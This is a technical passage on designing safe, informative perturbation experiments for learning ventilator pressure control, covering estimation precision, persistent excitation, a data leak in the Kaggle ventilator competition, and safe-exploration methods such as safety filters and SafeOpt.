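Suppose the team takes T samples, and let s_u be the standard deviation of the perturbation and s_w that of the disturbance. After removing the part of x' that x explains, the least-squares estimate of b misses the true value by

(sum of e × w) / (sum of e²)

The top is a sum of T products that average zero, each typically of size s_u × s_w. They partly cancel, so the sum is typically about s_u × s_w × √T. The bottom is about T × s_u². Dividing gives the standard error:

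standard error of b = s_w / (s_u × √T)

The next table takes s_w = 0.5 cmH2O. It assumes about 33 samples per inhalation and 20 breaths a minute.

| Perturbation size, s_u | Samples, T | Standard error of b | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 0.016 | 6 minutes |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.016 | 2.5 hours |

In the made-up example, b was either 0.1 or 0.3. A standard error of 0.016 easily separates them, while one of 0.16 does not.

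Halving the size of the perturbations requires four times as many samples for the same precision. Whether smaller perturbations are safer therefore depends on how harm grows with the size of the deviations they cause. Going from s_u = 1 to s_u = 0.1 makes each deviation ten times smaller but requires a hundred times as many, so the total deviation is ten times larger. If harm grew in proportion to size, the larger perturbations would be safer. If it grew with the square of size, the two would be equally harmful. If the small deviations fell below a threshold under which there is no harm, the smaller perturbations would be safer. Clinical limits on pressure suggest something like a threshold, but nobody has measured it for single breaths.

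A patient's lungs may also change during a two-and-a-half-hour experiment, in which case the estimate would be an average over different lung conditions. Where possible, reducing s_w is better than running a long experiment, for instance by using a less noisy pressure sensor, because halving the disturbance improves precision as much as doubling the perturbation and adds no exposure.

The formula also assumes that each disturbance is unrelated to those before it. A partial leak violates this assumption because it lowers many readings in a row. The baseline controller responds by opening the valve, so the command rises while the leak lowers the pressure, and a regression on the total command can underestimate b. The team can avoid this by estimating the effect from the perturbation e alone, since it drew e at random and the leak did not influence the draw. This requires recording e separately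 from the total command.

### Persistent excitation

A model of a real lung has more than two unknown parameters, so the commands have to vary in more than one way. Excitation is variation in the commands that is sufficient to reveal how the system responds. It is persistent if every stretch of data of some fixed length contains sufficient variation, not just the first.

At each time step, engineers collect the model's inputs (past pressures and commands) in a vector z. For each stretch of data, they find the combination of these inputs that varies least. If each input averages zero, the variance of this combination is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of z × zᵀ. Excitation is persistent if this variance stays above a fixed positive number in every stretch.

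With u = −x, the sum x + u is always zero, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. If x has a variance of 1, adding a perturbation with s_u = 0.1 raises this eigenvalue to about 0.005, and s_u = 1 raises it to 0.38. The eigenvalue depends on the units, so a team should put pressures and commands on comparable scales before comparing eigenvalues.

Perturbations need to vary over time as well as be large enough, because a constant one may not reveal the delay between a command and its effect on the pressure. Suppose, ignoring the gradual filling of the lung, that the pressure depends on the last three commands with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding a constant 10 to the commands eventually raises the pressure by 4. It would do the same if the weights were 0, 0 and 0.4, so a model fitted to the settled readings could not determine the delay. The sudden change when the addition begins does reveal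 it, because the first three readings are 1, 3 and 4 above the starting pressure in the first case, and 0, 0 and 4 above it in the second.

The triangular pulses in the ventilator study varied in size, timing and length, which helps separate the effects of commands at different delays. The start-of-breath perturbation always began when the target jumped. If it were the only perturbation used, a delayed response to the command would be harder to distinguish from something that happens at the same point in every breath.

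### What theory says about adding noise

Researchers have analysed this kind of exploration most thoroughly for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus a disturbance, and the cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and command. Researchers score a learning method by its regret, which is its total cost minus that of the best fixed linear controller over the same time.

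Simchowitz and Foster analyse a method that starts with a controller known to keep the system stable and works in periods, each twice as long as the last. In each period it estimates the system from the data, computes the controller that would be optimal if the estimate were exact, and adds random noise to that controller's commands.

The best amount of noise follows from the standard error. In a period of τ steps, noise with variance s² adds a cost of roughly τ × s². It leaves an error in b of about 1/(s × √τ), taking s_w as 1. Near the optimum, the extra cost per step grows with the square of the error, so over the next τ steps the error costs about 1/s². The sum

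τ × s² + 1/s²

is smallest when s² = 1/√τ, and both terms then equal √τ. For a period of 1,024 steps the standard deviation of the noise would be 0.18 times that of the disturbance, and for a period of about a million steps it would be 0.03 times. Total regret grows with the square root of time, so running 100 times as long gives 10 times the total regret and a tenth of the regret per step.

Simchowitz and Foster also prove that no method can achieve slower growth on every similar system. A controller that stays close to the optimum produces almost no data that distinguishes the true system from similar ones, so it has to deviate deliberately to some extent. For linear systems without constraints, more sophisticated exploration can at best improve the constants.

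Those constants are too loose for planning an experiment, because they call for far more samples than a simple system would normally need. The guarantee requires the errors in the estimated system to be below 1/(54 × P⁵), where P is the size of the matrix that describes the cost of controlling the system optimally. For P = 2, that limit is about 0.0006. By the standard-error formula with s_u = s_w, reaching it takes about three million samples, or 25 hours of continuous sampling at 33 samples a second.

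The noise in this method can also occasionally be arbitrarily large, and the method does not enforce a pressure limit. In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018) add noise of limited size to a controller designed to respect limits. They require the controller to stay within those limits for every possible sequence of perturbations and other disturbances, and for every system consistent with what the team already knows.

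The made-up example shows how this works. With a − bk = 0.6, deviations die away by 40% at each step, so the largest deviation that can build up is

(b × largest perturbation + largest disturbance) / 0.4

If disturbances never exceed 0.5 cmH2O and the limit is 5 cmH2O from the target, b × (largest perturbation) can be at most 1.5. The largest allowed perturbation is therefore 15 if b = 0.1 but only 5 if b = 0.3. Until the team knows which value of b is right, it must use 5. If b turns out to be 0.1, the perturbation was a third of the size it could have been, and the experiment needed nine times as many samples.

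Dean and colleagues found the same relation in a simulated system with two states. Tighter limits allowed less excitation, and better initial estimates allowed more. They also prove an error bound with the same dependence on s_w, s_u and √T as the formula above. Their method must start with rough estimates of the system that have known error limits, and they say that no safety guarantee is possible without such knowledge.

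Later work keeps improving the controller during exploration. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) does this while meeting fixed constraints. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) report in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic* that earlier methods for systems with several states achieved regret that grows as T to the power 2/3. Their method recovers regret that grows as the square root of T. It computes an optimistic policy and moves it back towards a known safe one until it can verify that the constraints hold.

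However, Hutchinson and colleagues satisfy a weaker constraint, which is that each limit must hold at each step with at least a chosen probability. At 33 steps a second, a probability of 99.9% would allow one violation every 30 seconds on average. To reduce that to one every eight hours, the team would need a probability of about 99.9999%.

### Which assumptions fail for lungs

| Assumption | Ventilated lungs |
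|---|---|
| The response is linear | The valve's curve is steep and then flat, resistance grows with flow, and a full lung is stiffer |
| The controller measures the whole state | It measures airway pressure, but not the volume in the lung or the patient's muscular effort |
| The system stays the same | Mucus can change it within minutes |
| Disturbances are independent and average zero | A cough or an attempt to breathe lasts for many steps |
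| Costs are quadratic | Too much pressure may injure, while the same shortfall may be harmless for one breath |
| A safe starting controller exists | This holds only for lungs on which somebody has tested the baseline |

A test lung does not change over time or make breathing efforts, so those problems do not arise. Its response is still nonlinear, except to small perturbations around one pressure and flow. The missing volume measurement is less serious, because a model can infer much of the volume from past pressures and commands. The theory therefore supports the general plan of adding limited noise to a safe controller and explains how precision depends on the size of the noise and the length of data collection, but its safety guarantees do not carry over to a patient.

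Some methods drop the assumption of linearity. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems*, start from a device's existing controller and repeatedly try variants of it. They pick each variant at random, favouring those that look good given the data so far. They prove that the average squared state stays bounded, but such a bound would not prevent a single breath from exceeding a pressure limit.

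### Getting more information from the same disturbance

In the process industries, engineers call an experiment "plant-friendly" if it yields the necessary data without disrupting production more than the operators will accept. They limit the size and frequency of input changes and how far the output deviates. A "patient-friendly" experiment likewise yields the necessary data while staying within what the patient can tolerate.

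The distribution of the perturbation affects how many samples are needed. If no perturbation may exceed 10 units in either direction, the most informative independent noise switches at random between +10 and −10, which gives s_u = 10. Drawing values uniformly between −10 and 10 gives s_u = 5.8 and needs three times as many samples as switching for the same precision. Gaussian noise with three standard deviations equal to 10 gives s_u = 3.3 and needs nine times as many. On a lung, each value should be held for several time steps, because the effects of rapid switching average out.

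The order of pulses also affects the peak pressure. The 40 mL triangular pulse in the earlier calculation raised the pressure by up to 6.0 cmH2O on a lung with R = 20 and C = 10. If a negative pulse of the same size comes first, it leaves the lung 40 mL short and lowers the pressure by 4 cmH2O, so the positive pulse peaks only 2.0 cmH2O above the unperturbed breath. Compared with the single pulse, the pair doubles the total squared perturbation and cuts the peak excess pressure by two-thirds. On a lung with C = 50, the peak excess falls only from 4.4 to 3.6 cmH2O.

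These figures leave out feedback. A baseline controller with a large accumulated term would open the valve during the shortfall and could then push the pressure too high, so the team needs to test the pair of pulses on its own baseline. The two pulses also take 0.8 seconds together, which is most of a one-second inhalation.

Experiment design matters even more for slower devices. An insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, and the effect on blood glucose lasts for hours. If each perturbation needed three hours, a team could make eight a day, and 1,000 would take about four months. The team would have to choose a few well-timed changes, keep meals and exercise regular to reduce s_w, and start from a good physiological model so that fewer parameters are unknown.

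### The Kaggle competition

The public dataset that Diao and Wang describe comes from a contest that Google's researchers ran in 2021 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants received 75,450 training breaths that included the pressures and predicted the pressures in another 50,300. The score was the average absolute error while the ventilator was pushing gas in. A live leaderboard used 19% of the test breaths, and the final ranking used the other 81%.

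For each test breath, entrants had the lung's R and C and the valve commands at every time step, so they could use the whole breath at once. *Notes about Sequence Modelling* (2021), by one entrant, includes code that loads all 80 time steps together. Oguiza reports in *Key takeaways from Kaggle's most recent time series competition* that almost all gold-medal teams used networks that read the sequence both forwards and backwards.

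The best error was about 0.12 cmH2O a week before the deadline and then fell to about 0.05, according to Keio Computer Society's slides on the leading entries, *Kaggle上位者解法紹介* (2021). The winning team had noticed that a PID controller produced the commands, and it calculated the pressures by running the PID rule backwards.

A controller with only a proportional part shows the trick. Let the gain be 2 and the target 30. The rule is command = 2 × (30 − pressure), so a recorded command of 10 means

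pressure = 30 − 10/2 = 25

With an accumulated term, a solver can recover the pressure from the commands one step at a time, without any knowledge of the lung. With P = 2, I = 0.5 and a target of again 30, the command at the first step is 2.5 × error, because the accumulated error equals the present error. A command of 25 therefore means an error of 10 and a pressure of 20. At the next step the command is 2.5 × error + 0.5 × 10, so a command of 15 means an error of 4 and a pressure of 26.

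A solver also has to find the gains and the target, but few values are plausible. The grid search by Suo and colleagues had 2,400 combinations of P, I and target for each lung. A guess is easy to check because the equipment's limited resolution means the pressures in the dataset take only 950 distinct values. The right gains give pressures that match those values throughout the breath, while wrong gains mostly give pressures that fall between them.

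Keio Computer Society reports that the winners' calculated pressures matched the measured ones for 66% of the data. This is a secondary account, but other evidence agrees with it. callmeBalloch's *google brain ventilator pressure prediction*, a repository of code from the winning entry, gives an error of 0.1209 for a neural network that used only the commands, the times, R and C. If 66% of the data had no error and the rest had errors of 0.12 to 0.15, the average would be 0.04 to 0.05. Oguiza writes that at least three teams found this legal leak and finished first, second and fourth. A Weights & Biases forum page, *#6 Chai Time Kaggle Talks with Kaggle Competition Master Gilles Vandewiele*, also lists "PID matching" as part of the winning solution.

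The inversion works only where the command is an exact function of the pressures. If a command of 10 includes an unknown perturbation of 6, the baseline gave only 4, and the pressure is 28 rather than the 25 that the inversion would return. Much of the competition data therefore probably came from a PID controller with no random perturbation, or with one that the teams could reconstruct. In the unperturbed breaths, the only information about b comes from changes in the gains and targets. Such changes can be informative, so the data may still be useful, but the 75,450 breaths contain much less independent variation than one would expect from so many.

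The match also undermines the test. The command at each step was computed from the pressure that entrants had to predict, so the commands partly revealed that pressure. The leading scores therefore measure how well teams reconstructed the controller as well as how well they modelled the lung. Even the networks that did not explicitly invert the controller may have learned some of the inversion from the commands.

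Training a new controller on a model that had learned the inversion would be dangerous. In the proportional example, the model predicts a pressure of 25 for a command of 10, but only 30 − 20/2 = 20 if the new controller opens the valve further, to 20. It has learned that more gas lowers the pressure, because the old controller opened the valve further when the pressure was low.

The learned simulator that Suo and colleagues built avoids the leak because it predicts the next pressure from past pressures and past commands only. The controller had not yet measured the next pressure when it gave those commands, so running the PID rule backwards reveals only pressures that the simulator already has. But the ambiguity between a and b remains. If the commands depend entirely on past pressures, such a simulator can predict every recording well and still be wrong about the effect of a new command.

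### Checks before collection stops

A team can run the following checks on each lung setting while it is still collecting data:

1. **Try to predict the command.** Fit a model that predicts each command from the target and from past pressures and commands, including the pressure the controller had just read. The standard deviation of what remains is the effective s_u. If it is near zero, the data have the weakness that the Kaggle teams exploited.
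2. **Count the commands that the valve could not follow.** By the rough valve formula from Google's lung simulator, additions of 70 and 100 would give identical flows until they began to fade.
3. **Find the least varied combination of inputs.** Calculate the smallest eigenvalue separately for the start and the middle of the inhalation. A good average can hide a part of the breath with almost no excitation.
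4. **Measure the uncertainty by resampling whole breaths.** Draw breaths at random from the data, with repeats allowed, refit the model, and do this several hundred times. The spread of the results shows how well the data determine each number. Dean and colleagues note that resampling methods usually give tighter error estimates than theoretical bounds. Samples within a breath are related, so resampling individual time steps would make the uncertainty look too small.
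5. **Convert the uncertainty into pressure.** Suppose the standard error of b is 0.016 and a controller has to raise the pressure from 25 to 30 in one step. If b is really 0.3 and the estimate is two standard errors too low, the pressure overshoots by about 0.4 cmH2O. If b is really 0.1, the same error causes an overshoot of about 1.4. The team should set its tolerance in cmH2O.
6. **Compare early and late data.** Fit the model to each half of the session. If the results differ by more than their uncertainty allows, the lung or the sensor has changed, and more data of the same kind will not help.
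7. **Predict perturbations that the model has not seen.** Hold back some whole breaths with triangular pulses and check that the model predicts both the size and the delay of the response. Low error on unperturbed breaths is not enough.

The team should choose the stopping rule in advance. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) stop exploring when the largest uncertainty anywhere in the set of controls they currently judge safe falls below a threshold. The largest value is a better criterion than the average because training may push the controller into the region where the model is worst. Their uncertainty estimate assumes that the system responds smoothly, so it could be too low if a valve sticks or suddenly saturates.

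If the data fail a check, the team can use the standard-error formula to get a first estimate of how much more data it needs. A standard error twice the target requires four times the data in total. If collecting that much would exceed the agreed limit on exposure, the team should redesign the perturbations or reduce the disturbance before it collects any more.

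## Extending the explored range with safety filters and growing safe sets

Perturbations with fixed ranges leave some useful commands untried. On the test lung with R = 20 and C = 10, every perturbation that Suo and colleagues used ended within the first 0.6 seconds of the breath. After that, the data contain only the gentle baseline's commands, so they include no examples of the stronger correction that the trained controller might need at 0.7 seconds.

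A team can extend the range by repeating the staged procedure by hand, or it can use one of several published methods that calculate which new actions are safe enough to try. Some of these methods' guarantees are certain if the assumptions hold, some hold with a stated probability, and some hold only on average. A guarantee may cover a single step, a breath or a whole experiment.

### Returning to the baseline in unfamiliar states

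The method closest to the ventilator protocol is PI-SRL, which García and Fernández describe in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. Like the protocol, it adds random noise to a safe controller, but it updates the controller as it finds better actions, so the explored range can move.

The program keeps a memory of cases. Each case is a state, the action to take there and the return that usually follows. At each step, the program finds the stored state nearest to the present one:

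- If the distance is at most a threshold θ, the state is known. The program takes the stored action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
- If the distance is greater than θ, the state is unknown. The baseline controller takes over until the system is back in a known state.

Before exploring, the program fills its memory by imitating the baseline. When García and Fernández stored everything the baseline did in a simulated helicopter task, 600,000 cases from 100 episodes, the resulting policy still crashed continuously. They instead let the program act from its own memory, use the baseline only in unknown states, and store a new case each time it does. During exploration, the program learns only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far, so that a bad experiment doesn't spoil the policy.

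The noise size σ determines the risk. When σ is zero, the program discovers nothing, and when σ is high, it often ends up in unknown states. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so it would also need to be clipped for use on a ventilator.

PI-SRL has no proven limit on the probability of harm. It assumes that known states are harmless and that the baseline can usually recover from unknown ones. The second assumption fails in states like those Hans and colleagues called supercritical, where no controller can prevent the damage. When commands are delayed, a lung may already be in such a state when the program first detects that the state is unknown.

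A ventilator team would also have to define the distance between states. Suppose the state consists of lung pressure in cmH2O and added volume in millilitres. A change of 10 cmH2O then counts for less than a change of 20 mL, although the pressure change matters far more. If the team measures volume in litres instead, the 20 mL change becomes 0.02 and barely affects the distance. The choice of units therefore affects which states the program treats as safe.

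### Why a limit on average cost permits violations

Many reinforcement-learning methods express safety as a limit on expected total cost. They assign a cost to each undesirable event and search for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. Constrained policy optimisation, a well-known method of this type, improves the policy in small steps, each intended to keep the expected cost within the limit.

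A budget on expected cost limits only the average, so it permits some violations. Suppose each breath above 40 cmH2O has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average of 0.01 per breath. At 20 breaths a minute, a policy that meets the budget can still exceed 40 cmH2O twelve times an hour. If the average is also taken over several lungs, all the violations could occur in the stiffest one.

Discounting weakens the limit further. These methods usually multiply a cost by γ for every step before it occurs, so with γ = 0.99, a violation at the end of a 300-step run counts for 5% as much as one at the start.

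During learning, the program has to estimate the average cost from a limited number of runs. A policy that violates the limit in 3% of breaths, three times the permitted rate, would still appear to meet the budget in about one in five samples of 100 breaths, because those samples would contain at most one violation. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, note that such methods avoid large steps into unexplored settings but that their guarantees hold only in expectation.

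A ventilator team using constrained policy optimisation would have to define a cost function for each kind of harm and set a limit it could defend. Limiting the average cost is reasonable for harm that accumulates, such as the total extra pressure over a session, but it is a poor way to guard against a single dangerous breath.

### Correcting one command at a time

A safety filter checks each command just before it reaches the device. The learning program can propose anything, and the filter changes the proposal only if it could lead to a violation. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, give a common form of the one-step correction. Let h be the margin to the limit. The filter sends the command closest to the proposal that satisfies

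rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. (In general, the right-hand side can be any suitable increasing function of h with a minus sign.) The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

For a limit of 30 cmH2O inside the lung, h = 30 − pressure. That pressure rises at flow / C, so the condition becomes

flow ≤ α × C × (30 − pressure)

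With α = 5 per second and C = 10 mL/cmH2O, this gives:

| Pressure inside the lung (cmH2O) | Highest permitted flow (L/s) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 28 | 0.1 |

If the program proposes 0.8 litres per second at a pressure of 20, the filter sends 0.5. A proposal of 0.3 passes unchanged.

This filter tolerates some error in compliance because it keeps measuring the pressure. Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose the program always asks for the highest permitted flow, starting from 10 cmH2O, and the filter updates every 30 milliseconds. The highest pressures are then:

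| | True C = 10 | True C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 30 | 30 |
| Commands act 90 ms late | 31 | 41 |

In the worst case, the filter assumes a compliance of 10 but the lung is twice as stiff. By the time the measured pressure shows this, the controller has sent three more commands that have not yet taken effect.

### Keeping a backup plan ready

A predictive safety filter deals with delay by looking several steps ahead. Before it sends a command, it confirms that a safe way out will still exist afterwards. At each step, it does the following:

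1. Predict the effect of the commands already sent, then of the proposed command.
2. Predict what happens if a backup plan follows, such as closing the inlet valve.
3. Check that the pressure stays within the limit throughout, for every lung the team considers plausible, and that the plan ends in a state where the device can safely remain.
4. If the check succeeds, send the command and store the backup plan. If it fails, send the next command from the plan stored earlier.

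Suppose the pressure inside the lung is 24 cmH2O, the limit is 30, and three earlier commands of 0.4 litres per second have not yet taken effect. Each will last 30 milliseconds and add 12 mL. The program proposes 1.0 litre per second for one step, after which the inlet valve would close.

| Compliance (mL/cmH2O) | Pressure after the three earlier commands | Highest new flow for one step (L/s) |
|---|---|---|
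| 10 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 31.2 | None |

If the team is sure that C is at least 8, the filter rejects the proposal. It can then close the inlet, as the stored plan specifies, or use the nearest acceptable command, 0.4. But if C is really 5, the commands already sent will push the pressure past the limit even if the filter closes the inlet.

The guarantee holds with certainty at every step as long as the real lung and machine stay within the team's stated bounds. Each command that passes the filter leaves a checked backup plan for the next step, so the filter always has a safe choice. A ventilator team would have to supply bounds on compliance, resistance and total delay, a measured valve curve, and an estimate of the pressure inside the lung. For use on a patient, the backup plan would also have to end with the baseline controller delivering breaths again.

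The filter extends the range by letting a team use much larger and more varied perturbations than would be safe without it, but it does not choose informative commands. Close to the limit, it will often replace the random command with one that depends only on the pressure, which brings back the ambiguity caused by feedback. The team should record the command that reached the valve and use it for the excitation checks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also notes that these filters do not guarantee finding the best controller.

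### When no command passes the filter

If the model is very uncertain, a filter may be unable to certify any command as safe. Most methods then switch to a backup controller. Capone and colleagues consider systems without a backup controller, and collect data at that moment so that the filter can certify commands again.

The method models the system with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows away from it. For each command, the method calculates the lowest and highest plausible rates of change of the margin h. It normally uses the lowest, so that the filter is safe even if the model is somewhat wrong. If no command passes with the lowest rate, the method sends the command whose highest plausible rate is greatest, measures what happens, and updates the model, so that a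 bad result at least rules that command out.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits for the whole run and needs only a finite number of such experiments. This requires a known bound on how fast the system can move, a known bound on how irregular its response is, a starting point well inside the limits, and sufficiently frequent measurements. (The paper prints the condition on the sampling interval the wrong way round, but its explanation is clear.)

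Capone and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a car's cruise control and a quadrotor drone. With a measurement every 0.00001 seconds, the filter became usable after about six seconds for the car and two for the drone, and neither violated its limits. They also ran 100 simulations at each of several sampling rates. At low rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than random exploration.

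That sampling rate is about 3,000 times the ventilator's 33 measurements a second. The method also relies on seeing the effect of a command almost at once, which tubing delays prevent. A ventilator rarely needs the method for a pressure limit, because closing the inlet is already known to stop the pressure from rising. The method would be more relevant where nobody knows whether raising or lowering a setting is safe. For instance, raising PEEP can improve one patient's oxygen level and lower another's blood pressure.

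### Growing a set of safe settings

SafeOpt (2015) chooses settings for a whole run, such as the size of a perturbation or a pair of PID gains, instead of individual commands. It starts from at least one safe setting and uses each result to judge which similar settings are also safe.

The original version required performance to stay above a minimum. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to separate safety limits, because a controller with high gains can have a low average error and still overshoot dangerously. Their version repeats these steps:

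1. Fit one Gaussian process to the performance results and one to each safety margin.
2. For every setting, calculate the lowest and highest plausible values, which are the prediction minus and plus β standard deviations.
3. Mark a setting as safe if it is close enough to one already in the safe set. The test is: lowest plausible margin at the old setting − L × distance ≥ 0. Here L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change.
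4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow.
5. Test whichever of these has the most uncertain result, then start again.

Suppose the setting is the peak command that a pulse adds, and the airway pressure limit is 40 cmH2O. A pulse of 10 gives a highest pressure of 31, a margin of 9. The standard deviation is 0.5, so with β = 2 the lowest plausible margin is 9 − 2 × 0.5 = 8. The team believes that each extra unit of command raises the peak pressure by at most 0.4 cmH2O. Every setting within 8 / 0.4 = 20 units of the tested pulse is therefore safe, so the method allows a pulse of 30 but not 31.

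Suppose the method tests 30 and measures a peak of 36, with the same uncertainty. The lowest plausible margin is now 3, so the safe set extends 7.5 units beyond 30. The method accepts 37 and rejects 38. Its steps get smaller as it approaches the limit.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) present StageOpt in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The method first grows the safe set until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance, and only then looks for the best setting. In simulations on a grid of 25 × 25 settings, it grew the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. They also used it to choose spinal stimulation for a paralysed patient. A team that only wants training data can stop after the growing stage, because it needs broad coverage rather than the single best setting.

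Both methods guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tested in an experiment is safe. This is much stronger than guaranteeing the same probability for each test separately. Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with a method that has only a per-test guarantee. To keep the total failure probability to 0.1 over 100 tests, they had to limit that method's failure probability to 0.001 per test, which made it too cautious to find the best setting. The guarantee covers only one experiment. With δ = 0.05, a team that repeats the experiment on 20 lungs could have a 64% chance of at least one violation if the failures are independent.

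A ventilator team would have to supply a safe starting setting, the Gaussian process's assumptions about smoothness, a value for the Lipschitz constant L, and a bound on the measurement noise. It could treat lung resistance (R) and compliance (C) as context, which Berkenkamp and colleagues use to transfer results between similar conditions. The number of settings is a more serious limit, because the methods check a list of candidates, and five parameters with 25 values each give almost ten million combinations. SafeOpt can therefore tune the size, timing and length of a pulse, but not the weights of a neural network.

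### How a wrong smoothness assumption breaks the guarantee

In the example, the method accepted a pulse of 37 because it assumed that the peak rises by at most 0.4 cmH2O per unit. Suppose the peak really rises by 0.25 cmH2O per unit up to a setting of 32 and by 1.5 per unit after that. The tests at 10 and 30 would still give the results described, so they would not reveal the change. At 37, the peak would reach 44 cmH2O, 4 above the limit.

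A ventilator could easily behave like this, because raising the command from 40 to 50 adds about six times as much flow as raising it from 20 to 30, according to the rough valve formula from Google's lung simulator. With L = 1.5, the method would have accepted only settings up to 15 after its first test. It would have needed several more tests to reach 30, but would not have tried 37.

Some versions leave out L because it is hard to determine, and rely on the Gaussian process's prediction for the new setting itself. This moves the smoothness assumption into the model's length scale, roughly the distance over which results stay similar. Take a length scale of 20 units and a margin that typically varies by 10 cmH2O. After the first test at 10, the model gives:

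| New setting | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lowest plausible margin (β = 2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 | Accept |
| 20 | 7.9 | 4.7 | −1.5 | Refuse |

If the team sets the length scale to 40 instead, the lowest plausible margin at 20 becomes 3.7, and the method accepts 20 even though no new measurement supports the change.

A poorly chosen β can also make SafeOpt unsafe. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of replaced the β from the theorem with a convenient number such as 2, 3 or 4. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on a simulated function, it tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. The model had the right length scale and L was set slightly cautiously, so the failures came from the choice of β.

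The theorem's β is the sum of a noise term and the true function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is relative to the model's assumptions. The norm was 10 in these simulations, so β should have been at least 10. Nobody knows the norm of a real lung's response, and Fiedler and colleagues consider it very difficult to derive from ordinary engineering knowledge. A β of 10 would also slow exploration. In the ventilator example, it would reduce the lowest plausible margin after the first test from 8 to 4, and the first extension from 20 units to 10.

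*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) proposes a variant that relies only on the Lipschitz bound L and a maximum measurement error for safety. The Gaussian process still suggests what to test, but its errors can no longer make a test unsafe. If both bounds are correct, every test is certain to be safe. The team cannot simply estimate L from early tests, because those tests already have to be safe. The paper suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulation.

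This is feasible for a ventilator if the team measures pulses by their added flow instead of the valve command. In the earlier calculation without feedback, a 0.4-second pulse peaking at 0.2 litres per second raised the pressure by at most 6.0 cmH2O at C = 10 and 9.0 at C = 5. L is therefore 30 cmH2O per litre per second at C = 10 and 45 at C = 5. A team that can't rule out the stiffer lung should use 45, and a higher value for large pulses because resistance grows with flow.

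### Allowing for random variation between runs

The same setting can give different results on different breaths, for example if a patient coughs during one of them. The method of Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, whose stopping rule was described earlier, therefore tests each setting many times. It estimates how the system moves, how likely it is to be within the limits at each moment, and how likely it is to end in a state from which the next run can start. On a ventilator, this last condition means that the lung has to return to PEEP before the next breath.

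The method needs one setting that is known to be safe and to allow a reset. With high probability, every setting it selects has at least a 1 − ε chance of being within the limits at each moment. This guarantee is weaker than a 1 − ε chance that the whole breath is safe. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of breath, and each exceeds the limit at a different moment. At any moment, 90% of breaths are within the limit, yet every breath exceeds it at some point. A ventilator team would do better to apply the method to the highest pressure in each breath.

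Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object moving in two dimensions, with 1,000 rounds of exploration. They used the same tolerance for safety violations and failed resets:

| Tolerance | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability. It was measured over settings from the whole range, including many that the strict limits had kept the method from exploring. The model probably predicts a safety close to zero wherever it has no data, which is cautious but gives little information about the system. The theory also requires the number of runs per setting to grow roughly as the cube of the number of settings for a sufficiently smooth system, so testing twice as many settings takes about 16 times as many runs in total.

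### Falling back on a conservative policy

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026), can train a complete neural-network policy on a real system. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly, which might come from existing records or a simulator. It also trains a model of the system that outputs uncertainty estimates with its predictions.

During a real run, the program considers the new policy's proposed action at each step and calculates

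cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come

The program estimates the further cost as if the prior policy took over right after the proposed action, and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the cost so far plus this estimate is below the budget d, the program takes the action. Otherwise it uses the prior policy. For example, if the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 3, it takes an action with an estimated further cost of 1.5 but not one with 2.5.

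Between real runs, the program improves the new policy inside the model, where violations do no harm. It explores optimistically by adding a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over, and the program then adds a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely earn more by continuing. Each real run improves the model, which reduces the uncertainty penalty and lets the new policy act for longer.

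The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. By a further theorem, the total shortfall from the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. Both theorems require Gaussian noise, a safe prior policy, known bounds on how quickly and irregularly the system's response can change, and reliable uncertainty estimates from the model.

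The cost is still an average within each episode. Suppose a ventilator is allowed 1 cmH2O-second per breath above a limit of 30 cmH2O. A 30-millisecond spike to 60 cmH2O uses 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 cmH2O-seconds, which is within the allowance even if it happens in every breath. The paper lists limits on particular states as future work, so a ventilator would still need a separate pressure limit.

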